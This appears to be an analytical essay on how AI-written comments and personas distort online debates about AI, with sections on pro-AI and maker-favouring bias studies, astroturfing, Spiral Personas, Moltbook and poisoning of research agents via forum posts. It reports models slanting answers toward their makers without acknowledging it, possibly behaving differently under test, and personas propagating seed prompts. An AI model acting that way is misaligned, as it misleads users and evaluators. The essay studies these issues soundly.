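An AI-written comment that moderators leave in place does little to distort a debate if AI-written comments as a whole express the same range of views as human ones. If most of them take one side, readers may misjudge how popular that side is. This is a worry in discussions about AI because the companies that build language models gain or lose from what the public decides.

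### Share, lean and visibility

How far AI-written comments distort apparent opinion depends on their share of the discussion, their lean (how much the views in them differ from those in human comments) and their visibility. Let h be the share of human comments that favour a proposal, m the share of AI-written comments that favour it, and a the AI-written share of the comments people read. Apparent support is then

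h + a(m − h)

In a hypothetical forum debate, 40% of human comments favour a new data centre. The table shows how much support the data centre would appear to have at different values of a and m.

| AI-written share of comments read | m = 20% | m = 40% | m = 80% | m = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39.6% | 40% | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| 10% | 38% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 55% |

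Suppose 40% of the human comments in the thread favour the data centre, compared with 80% of the AI-written ones. If AI-written comments make up 10% of the thread, apparent support rises from 40% to 44%. If they are also three times as likely as human comments to reach the top of the page, they make up 25% of the top comments, and someone who reads only those sees an even split.

The share of comments that are AI-written also limits how far they can shift apparent support. At 2%, Pangram's figure for Reddit replies, 40% support among human-written comments can't appear as more than 41.2%, even if every AI-written comment is in favour.

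AI-written comments can lean differently from human-written ones without misrepresenting commenters' views. People who like AI may be more likely to have it write their comments. If each of them posts one comment and means it, 44% is the true level of support among the people commenting, and removing the AI-written comments would understate that support.

Some evidence suggests that AI-written posts are more visible. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that LinkedIn authors got more comments and reactions on their AI-generated or AI-edited posts than on their other posts. Because this compares each author's posts with one another, it can't be explained by popular authors using more AI, but it could be explained by people using AI for the posts they care most about.

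A post's argument may matter more than its author. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) classified 798 Reddit posts about data centres as against (246), in favour (96) or neither (456). Opposing posts drew an average of about 179 comments and favourable ones about 54. Favourable posts made up 28% of the posts that took a side but drew about 10% of the comments on those posts. Comment counts measure attention rather than agreement, since some comments under an opposing post may disagree with it. The results suggest that AI-written posts in favour of data centres would get relatively little attention on Reddit, though the study did not separate AI-written posts from human ones.

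### Do models favour AI in general?

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models three kinds of task. In one, the models answered 100 requests for advice on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. Each answer was a ranked list of five recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it appeared, it usually came first. It was in nearly every study and start-up list, but in only 41% of investment lists.

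Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, and in 2026 it may be a sensible answer to a question about start-ups. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore call this result "prominence" and use "bias" only for tasks where they could compare the answers with official records.

One of these tasks was to estimate salaries for 2,004 jobs in US labour records. Half were AI jobs, and the other half were non-AI jobs in the same occupation, state and industry. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. In a second version, the researchers swapped the job titles within 495 pairs and left the other details unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, but according to the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

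The swap shows clearly that the job title affects the prediction. Whether the models exaggerate is less certain, because the records give the "prevailing wage", a benchmark for employers who hire foreign workers. This benchmark usually depends on occupation, area and skill level, not on job title. Jobs matched on almost the same characteristics will have similar benchmarks even if employers pay more for AI skills, so part of the apparent overestimate could be correct.

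The last task avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials college programmes had awarded, given the previous year's number and other details. They overestimated the number by about 28% more for AI programmes than for similar programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. All 11 models showed this pattern. A general enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain the gap, since both groups were computing programmes. The models may have overestimated how fast AI programmes were growing.

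These results concern advice and numbers, but forum users mostly argue about whether AI is good or bad and what to do about it. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more relevant survey-based study by Bojic and others. It found that language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

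### Do models favour their makers?

A model might also favour the company that built it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two questions about the future of AI. In one, a user considering investing in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In the other, the user quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, which ends by tagging an AI company. The user then asks how likely any company is to reach AGI through language models by 2035.

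The answer to either question should not depend on which company the user names. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination of six companies and three wordings. The table shows how the average probability changed when the prompt named the model's own maker instead of another company.

| Model | Maker | Bubble bursts | AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|---|
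| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −2.3 points | Slightly higher |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | −6.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | −3.2 points | About the same as Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No bias | No bias |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | +1.2 points | −3.9 points |

Claude's answers were more favourable when the prompt named Anthropic. The GPT models showed no such effect, and Gemini's answers were less favourable when the prompt named Google. Gemini's result on the AGI question came mainly from one of the three wordings, so it may not reflect a stable trait.

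Answers to the bubble question may have an innocent explanation, since a model may take the question to be about whether the named company is a good investment. That explanation doesn't fit the AGI question, which is about any company. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They developed most of their tests on Claude, which makes Claude more likely to show a bias, and the GPT models may have no preference for OpenAI.

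In the bubble test, Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had changed the estimate. In the AGI test, most answers didn't mention the conflict. If a user copies only the forecast into a forum, readers there don't see even the partial warning.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked at bad news instead of forecasts. They registered their method in advance, then used 25 prompt templates to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

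A model may give a gentle answer about its maker's scandal because the scandal is minor or because the model is gentle about every company, so the answer alone does not show loyalty. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how much more favourable a company's models were about stories about that company, after allowing for differences between stories and between models. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else.

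| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence for partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. At each of the four, the newest model tested was the least partial. That could be real progress, or newer models could be better at detecting tests and behave differently during them. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended the partiality.

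Favouring one AI company is also different from favouring AI in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro was given an article about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and was asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It answered no, and added that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits for scraping copyrighted data. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, but it illustrates how a bias towards one AI company can produce text that defends that company and attacks another. On a forum where people use models from several companies, such biases could partly cancel out.

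### Why these results may not carry over to forums

In all three studies, the researchers asked a question and left the answer to the model, but people who post AI-written comments have often already decided what the comments should say. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes the campaign, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds and posted the comments on X next to links to real news stories. ChatGPT wrote these comments even though OpenAI depends on data centres, so any lean in the model did not stop people from using it to argue the opposite.

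The case doesn't show that AI-written text about AI is mostly hostile either. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had reached many people beyond its own accounts. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, and less reason to publicise a covert campaign in favour of data centres. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting against AI data centres, about 0.1% of a group of 200,000 suspect accounts.

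Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argues that stories about foreign influence make it easier to dismiss real opposition to data centres. He gives the example of Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a Utah data centre, who claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were working for China and later said he had none.

A count of comments can also overstate both support and opposition without any known use of AI. New Mexico's attorney general examined 17,419 public comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that between 10,000 and 10,600 of them contained the same letter of support. About 4,700 others, most of them opposed, came from 17 internet addresses. If the two groups don't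 overlap, about 2,100 to 2,700 comments remain. Some residents said their names were used on supportive comments without their permission, but the attorney general has not established who was responsible for any particular comment. A detector of AI-written text would be of little use here, because the problem is who sent the comments.

A model's own lean can affect a post more when the poster leaves more of the content to the model. Joos and colleagues describe uses ranging from brainstorming before writing to expanding a single idea into a full post. The lean can have little effect when the model only fixes the grammar, more when it adds an argument of its own, and the most when the poster just asks for a comment on an article about AI.

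A model left to choose its own points may also choose different ones from people. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and human comments on proposed US federal rules. When models were asked how a rule should change, only 18% to 30% of their feedback matched comments that people had made. The models criticised the rules in general terms, without the specific details, citations and arguments from experience found in human comments. AI-written comments about AI could therefore be vaguer than human ones without being more favourable to AI.

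The feedback also favoured some groups. Most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested agreed most with claims by government and least with those by labour unions, and asking a model to adopt a persona did not solve this. A similar pattern in a debate about AI and jobs would leave out many of the workers' arguments, but this is a guess, because the rules in the study cover all kinds of subjects.

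Models can also change the tone of a view someone gives them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue or answer social media posts about climate change (*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*). The models kept to the subject but weakened negative emotions, often making them neutral or even positive. An angry opponent of a data centre who asks a model for help might therefore post a milder objection than they would have written alone. Counting comments for and against wouldn't detect this change, because the comment would still oppose the data centre.

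The measured biases are also small compared with the differences between posters. Suppose 10% of the forecasts in a thread about the AI bubble come from Claude Opus 4.7, and all are 6.5 points too low because the prompts mentioned Anthropic. The thread's average forecast would fall by 0.65 points. By contrast, an operator can ask for comments that all take the same side. A model's bias still matters because it pushes everyone who uses the model in the same direction.

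### What nobody has measured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether AI-written forum posts about AI are more favourable to it than human posts. *The Infrastructure Divide* measured the stance of posts but not whether AI wrote them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined how Reddit users respond to people who use AI for legal problems, but analysed stance only in 4,993 human reactions out of 5,341. New accounts on Hacker News mention AI more often than established ones, but those mentions may be praise or complaints.

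The lean m in the formula is therefore unknown for discussions about AI, even in direction, and the 80% in the example is only an illustration. Models' advice tends to favour AI, so a favourable lean is plausible when posters leave the opinion to the model. When posters supply the opinion, the lean depends mostly on who chooses to use AI and could be favourable or unfavourable.

### A study that would settle it

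A study of real posts could collect every comment on a specific proposal, such as a county's plan to approve a data centre, soon after it is posted. Raters who don't know the detector's results would mark each comment as for, against or neither. If a language model does the rating, people should check a sample, because a model biased towards AI might label mild praise as neutral.

The researchers would then compare flagged and unflagged comments, but they would have to correct for false positives. Suppose 64% of flagged comments favour the data centre, compared with 40% of human comments, and 60% of the flags are right. If the wrongly flagged people hold the same views as everyone else, then

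0.64 = 0.60m + 0.40 × 0.40

and m is 80%. Without the correction, the study would report a lean of 24 points instead of 40. The researchers could test the assumption on comments from before ChatGPT about an older technology dispute, by checking whether the detector flags one side more often than the other.

This comparison can't separate the model's influence from the kind of people who use it. Comparing their AI-written comments with their earlier comments on AI would help, as long as they had not changed their minds.

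An experiment could isolate the model's influence. Researchers would ask participants privately what they think of the data centre and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- People who write a comment alone
- People who write a draft and have a model reword it
- People who tell a model their position and have it write the comment
- People who ask a model for a comment without stating a position

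Raters would judge the position each comment takes, and the researchers would compare it with the writer's private opinion. If comments were more favourable than their writers' opinions in the last group alone, the model's lean would matter only when people let it choose the position. Each group would need about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% support. The experiment should use models from several companies and include a proposal unrelated to AI, to show whether a model favours AI in particular or writes favourably about every proposal.

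An easier test would copy a design from finance. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026) had a model answer real posts from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum about investing, and compared its answers with people's replies. The model's answers were more optimistic about investments than the human replies, and telling it to answer as a professional investor narrowed the gap but did not close it. Researchers could do the same with posts about AI, without posting anything on the forum. This would measure what models write by default, but not how often people post it unchanged.

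To estimate how much this lean distorts discussion, researchers would also need to know how many people saw each comment. Only the platform has complete view counts, but outside researchers could record the order of comments several times a day and calculate the AI-written share of the top ten. That is closer to what a casual reader sees than the AI-written share of the whole thread.

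## Promotion of AI products and AI personas in discussions about AI

People can use a model to write comments that promote AI, even if it wouldn't do so by default. A company may pose as a satisfied user to make its product look better than it is. An AI persona, a named character that a chatbot plays, may argue that it is conscious or deserves rights, which can change what readers believe about AI minds. An organised campaign may make one side of a debate about AI policy look more popular than it is.

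### Vendors posing as users

Some sellers post paid recommendations on Reddit. Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* quotes one that charges $9.99 for a comment and $699.99 for a hundred, posted from "real, aged accounts". Another prepares its accounts for weeks before they first mention a brand, and a third advertises automated replies to every post by someone who seems to be shopping. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists a seller that charges $0.20 for a custom comment.

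These offers don't reveal who writes the comments. A seller may pay people, use a language model or post text that the buyer supplies. The trade is older than ChatGPT. In 2017, a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up Reddit. A price list is evidence that a service is on sale, but not that AI companies buy it.

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator of r/biohackers, a forum for people who experiment on their own health, described a likely case of covert promotion. Someone posted screenshots from an app called PepPal and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After other users replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, but 404 Media reports no admission from the makers. PepPal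 tracks peptide doses, so the case shows how a vendor could promote an AI tool but is not evidence that AI vendors do so.

Planted praise distorts readers' view of a product most in short threads. If one of three real users recommends a coding tool and its vendor adds two fake recommendations, apparent support rises from 33% to 60%. In a thread with 100 real users and the same initial support, two fake recommendations would raise it by about one percentage point.

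Fake recommendations can also lead a forum to ban a whole subject. r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because sellers had posted too much inauthentic content about them, and the ban applies to real users as well.

### What concentrated praise can prove

Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, looked for signs of paid posting in six knife communities on Reddit. When a few accounts keep praising one brand, people often treat it as proof of paid promotion. His analysis tests that pattern, though not in discussions about AI.

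Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments. He scored the 987 commenters with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, with extra weight for naming the same one each time. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy. Vijeh then shuffled the commenters' names among the mentions 1,000 times to estimate the share these accounts would have written by chance, which was 7.9%.

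The threads contained 1,471 such mentions, so the difference is about 50 mentions. For one brand, the 49 accounts wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with 8% expected by chance. This larger gap could still be due to chance, because comparing many brands will produce a few large gaps, especially among brands with few mentions.

Vijeh points out that a devoted fan, an employee posting in their own time or a regular from a brand's forum would leave the same pattern as a paid account. The shuffle also treats every mention as a separate event. Someone who enjoys advising buyers will do it repeatedly, so a few helpful people could push the total above what would be expected by chance.

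It was unclear from the accounts' histories whether they belonged to honest fans or were well-prepared paid accounts. On average they were 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 communities, about the same as a comparison group, so they were unlikely to be crude, newly created accounts. But sellers advertise old accounts with varied histories, and Novaknown found accounts registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents.

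An earlier version of the analysis found no concentration, because Vijeh had collected many threads soon after they were posted, before most of the recommendations arrived. That sample had only about 800 mentions, and the accounts made 7.6% of them, against 7.1% expected by chance. When a sample is small or collected early, finding no concentration is therefore weak evidence that a forum is free of such promotion.

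The same analysis of a forum about coding assistants would probably find concentration too, because people who use one assistant all day tend to recommend it. Proof of payment has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract, an invoice, or login data that connects the accounts to the company. This is true whether or not a model wrote the comments, which Vijeh did not test.

### AI stories at the top of Hacker News

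In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf sampled the top five Hacker News stories for each day of February 2026, a total of 140 places. AI stories took four of the five places on 4 and 12 February and arguably all five on 5 February. Only three days had no story about language models in the top five. AI stories therefore filled at least 34 of the 140 places (24%), and at most 79 (56%) if no other day had more than three.

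These shares may be higher than those among all submissions. In *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, beekthos found that 14.4% of new titles in 2026 contained the word "AI", up from 10.9% in 2025, with a peak of 15.9% in February 2026. beekthos suspects that voting helps AI stories reach the front page. But many stories about AI don't have the word in their title, and a wider list of terms, such as "LLM" and the names of models, raises the 2026 figure to 21.9%. If February's figure rose in the same proportion, it would be about 24%, the same as the lowest possible share of the top five. Votes may well have favoured AI stories, but the two counts don't prove it.

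lcamtuf also ran the stories through Pangram's detector and marked the ones it flagged as AI-written on a chart. One was the third story on 19 February, titled "AI is not a coworker, it's an exoskeleton". After reading all the flagged stories, lcamtuf agreed with the detector and thought it had missed a couple of others. This is a useful check for obvious mistakes, but it isn't independent, because lcamtuf already knew the detector's verdicts.

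Neither count measures promotion, because a story about AI may criticise it, and an independent blogger may use a model to write about a product they have no stake in. The sample contains one story that lcamtuf calls "submarine marketing" for an AI vendor, meaning an advertisement that looks like an ordinary article. Much of the other promotion on the site is open, as in Show HN, the category where people present their own projects. "AI" appears in 19.8% of titles there, and readers know that the poster wants them to like the product. The sample is good evidence that AI takes up a lot of readers' attention, but very weak evidence that vendors distort readers' opinions of AI products.

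### AI personas on Reddit

In 2025, some Reddit users began posting long messages in the name of an AI that they believed had awakened. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a LessWrong post, reviews hundreds of accounts. Most cases began with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and their number rose sharply around the start of April.

Typically, the owner of an ordinary, sometimes long-dormant account became interested in ChatGPT and then introduced a persona to several forums about AI consciousness. These posts contained a short preface by the owner and a manifesto by the persona. Soon the model wrote most of the account's comments, and in some cases the owner eventually stopped adding anything. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because they often wrote about spirals, which they treated as a symbol of consciousness and of unity among AIs.

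Some personas also published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others argued for AI rights and made similar demands to one another. When Lopez tried a few of the seeds, about half produced the intended kind of persona, even in a newer model. A reader who meets many such personas may think the AIs reached the same conclusion independently, when their users may have started with the same prompt.

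These posts often openly present an AI as the speaker, unlike comments that pass as a person's own. But readers usually can't see the conversation behind the post, including the seed, the user's questions and the replies the user chose not to share. Comments that the user no longer writes or signs may also lack any notice that a model wrote them.

Lopez's account is good evidence that such posts exist and resemble each other, but not of how common they are, because Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern. Lopez also lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, based on reading the accounts of people already affected. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much more common these traits were among them than among other people who post about chatbots.

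The comparison with parasites is also open to dispute. Lopez stresses that a biological parasite need not intend harm, and uses the word mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, notes that earlier discussion had mostly used the idea as a description, and asks what it would predict. People share prompts that produce striking text and others try them, which explains at least part of the pattern more simply. Lopez also found personas that opposed spiralism, and thought they just mirrored their users.

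### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and writing manifestos against humanity. However, people may have written or requested posts that look like the agents' own ideas, which is the reverse of the worry on most forums that a machine wrote what looks like a person's comment.

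*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises several investigations that found direct human involvement on Moltbook. The security company Wiz discovered an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The same flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. This is strong evidence about those screenshots, but it doesn't show what share of all posts came from people.

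To estimate how often people intervened, Li used posting times. The software that runs most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. One that posts four times in 45 minutes and then not again for 23 hours has a CoV of about 1.7. Li analysed 9,838 agents with at least five posts each:

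| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li uses a 44-hour shutdown as a test because, afterwards, every agent needed a person to log it in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and says this was because regular agents needed no manual setup and came back before people did. This contradicts the claim that every agent needed a person to log it in.

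The agents that Li classes as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent that runs every four hours runs only six times a day, so many either posted about twice per run or followed a different schedule. Irregular timing is also ambiguous, because an agent may post only when it finds something to respond to. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how regularly agents posted, and weaker evidence of who decided what they wrote.

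Li's best-known result is that none of six viral themes, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. If four agents were picked at random, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. Another theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", has a firmer explanation, because the site's instructions suggested posting about something the agent had helped its human with.

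An agent can post on a perfectly regular schedule for months and argue throughout for a view that its owner gave it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Because an owner may choose the view that the model then puts into words, people could influence most agents even though GPTZero classed almost all the Moltbook posts it sampled as AI-written.

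*Autoreflection* (2026) quotes posts from the site's first days in which agents wrote about being AI agents on a forum for AI agents. A model that has just read a description of such a forum could be expected to write this. Complaints about such posts appeared within ten days. In a post quoted in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), one agent mocks every "consciousness spiral" on the site and claims that agents write them while their owners are off work. This post is no better as evidence than the ones it criticizes, because the agent's owner may have asked for a cynical post.

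*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June. Among 30,076 AI agents that posted regularly, each agent's output became less varied over time and slightly more similar to that of the others. Lai and colleagues also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why some agents stayed unusual. The owners of the most varied agents gave them distinctive material, often from their own lives and interests, and changed it when the posts became repetitive. This was an observational study of a few keen users, so it can't prove that the owners' efforts caused the variety. But it gives no reason to count the same complaint from many agents as independent reports.

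### Why a persona's claims are poor evidence

A claim of consciousness is informative only if a conscious model would be more likely to make it than one without any experience. In terms of odds,

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if conscious / chance of the claim if not)

Suppose a seed prompt makes a chatbot say, in 95% of conversations, that it is awake, whether or not it has experiences. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the claim doesn't change the odds that the chatbot has experiences. Language models can write such a claim fluently in either case because they learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of fiction and philosophy about conscious machines.

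Selection makes posted claims even less informative, because a user who has a hundred dull conversations and one eerie one will post the eerie one, and other users will vote for it. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, another LessWrong post, is for people whose chatbot has picked its own name, often "Nova", and seemed thankful or blissful about who it had become. When many separate conversations lead to the same name, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the model or the prompt, even though each user can feel they have met an individual.

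The same argument applies to an AI's statements about what it wants. If an agent demands rights after its owner told it to value autonomy, the demand is weak evidence that it wants them, because the instruction could have produced the demand. A chatbot's denial that it has experiences is equally weak evidence, because a company can train it to deny them. Neither kind of statement settles whether AI systems have experiences. To study that question, researchers need evidence from settings where they know how the system was trained and prompted, and forum posts rarely include this information.

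These posts could mislead readers about AI minds, but how much is unknown. Li describes worldwide headlines and a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800% on the idea of machine sentience, but did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after reading the posts. Speculators may also buy a coin because they expect others to believe the story.

### Campaigns on AI policy

The best-documented use of AI-written text in an AI policy campaign is an operation, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments against American data centres. OpenAI's own records are strong evidence that AI wrote the comments, but the evidence that they affected apparent public support is weak, because few people seem to have seen them.

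The thousands of identical letters supporting Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico, are not evidence of AI-written text, because copying a letter doesn't require a language model. They could still easily have made the data centre look more popular than it was.

Researchers need separate evidence of payment and of AI writing. Suppose a developer pays 50 people to support a data centre in their own words, while 50 unpaid residents use ChatGPT to write comments against it. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag all the residents' comments and none of the paid ones, so removing the flagged comments would delete the sincere opposition and leave the paid support. No one has shown that a company or government paid members of the public to comment in either of the two documented cases.

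The AI-rights posts that Lopez describes are also about policy, and their similar demands could make them look like a coordinated movement. Lopez found users spreading prompts and setting up forums, but did not identify a central operator or funder. Some of the users hold the views they post and can be counted as supporters, but their personas can't be counted too, because one person with five personas would then appear as six supporters.

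### How planted comments reach AI answers

Planted comments can influence people who never visit the forum, because AI search tools find and summarise webpages and rely heavily on Reddit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site.

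Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that AI research tools often return to the same few user-written pages for many questions on a topic. A short promotional text on one of those pages can lead a tool to recommend the product and cite the forum as its source. They did not post anything on real sites, so they showed that the tools are vulnerable but not how often sellers exploit them. They could not run the full test on OpenAI's and Google's commercial tools. None of the defences they tried solved the problem without making the answers worse.

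Sellers are already trying to manipulate AI answers. 404 Media names a company that advertises placing brands on Reddit to change AI search results. Zhang and colleagues report that a forum about medical supplements recognised that it was a target and changed its moderation after early publicity about the researchers' work. These examples don't show how many AI answers such attempts have changed.

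A planted comment becomes harder to judge once an AI tool repeats it. On the forum, readers can see that only one account recommended the product, check that account's history and read the replies. An AI tool may summarize the same comment as "users recommend" and omit how many users did or whether anyone disagreed. Reddit told 404 Media that such promotion can backfire when users can tell it isn't authentic. That may protect people who read the thread, but someone who reads only the summary may never see the objections.

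The text can then return to a forum when someone asks an AI tool which product to buy and pastes the answer into another thread as their own advice. Anyone who searches later will find two threads that seem to agree, although both go back to one planted comment. This is plausible because people do paste AI answers into forums, but no study described here has followed a comment through all these steps.

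Some people try a slower method, which is to add to the text that companies use to train their next models. Lopez found that many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to get spiralism into that training data. The manifestos' stated purpose doesn't show that they succeeded, and it would be hard to trace a change in a later model's behaviour to a few forum posts.

The documented attempts to influence AI search promote products. A campaign about AI policy could use the same methods. Someone who asked an AI tool what local people think of a data centre might then get the campaign's comments as public opinion. Nobody has yet traced comments from either of the data-centre cases into an AI answer.
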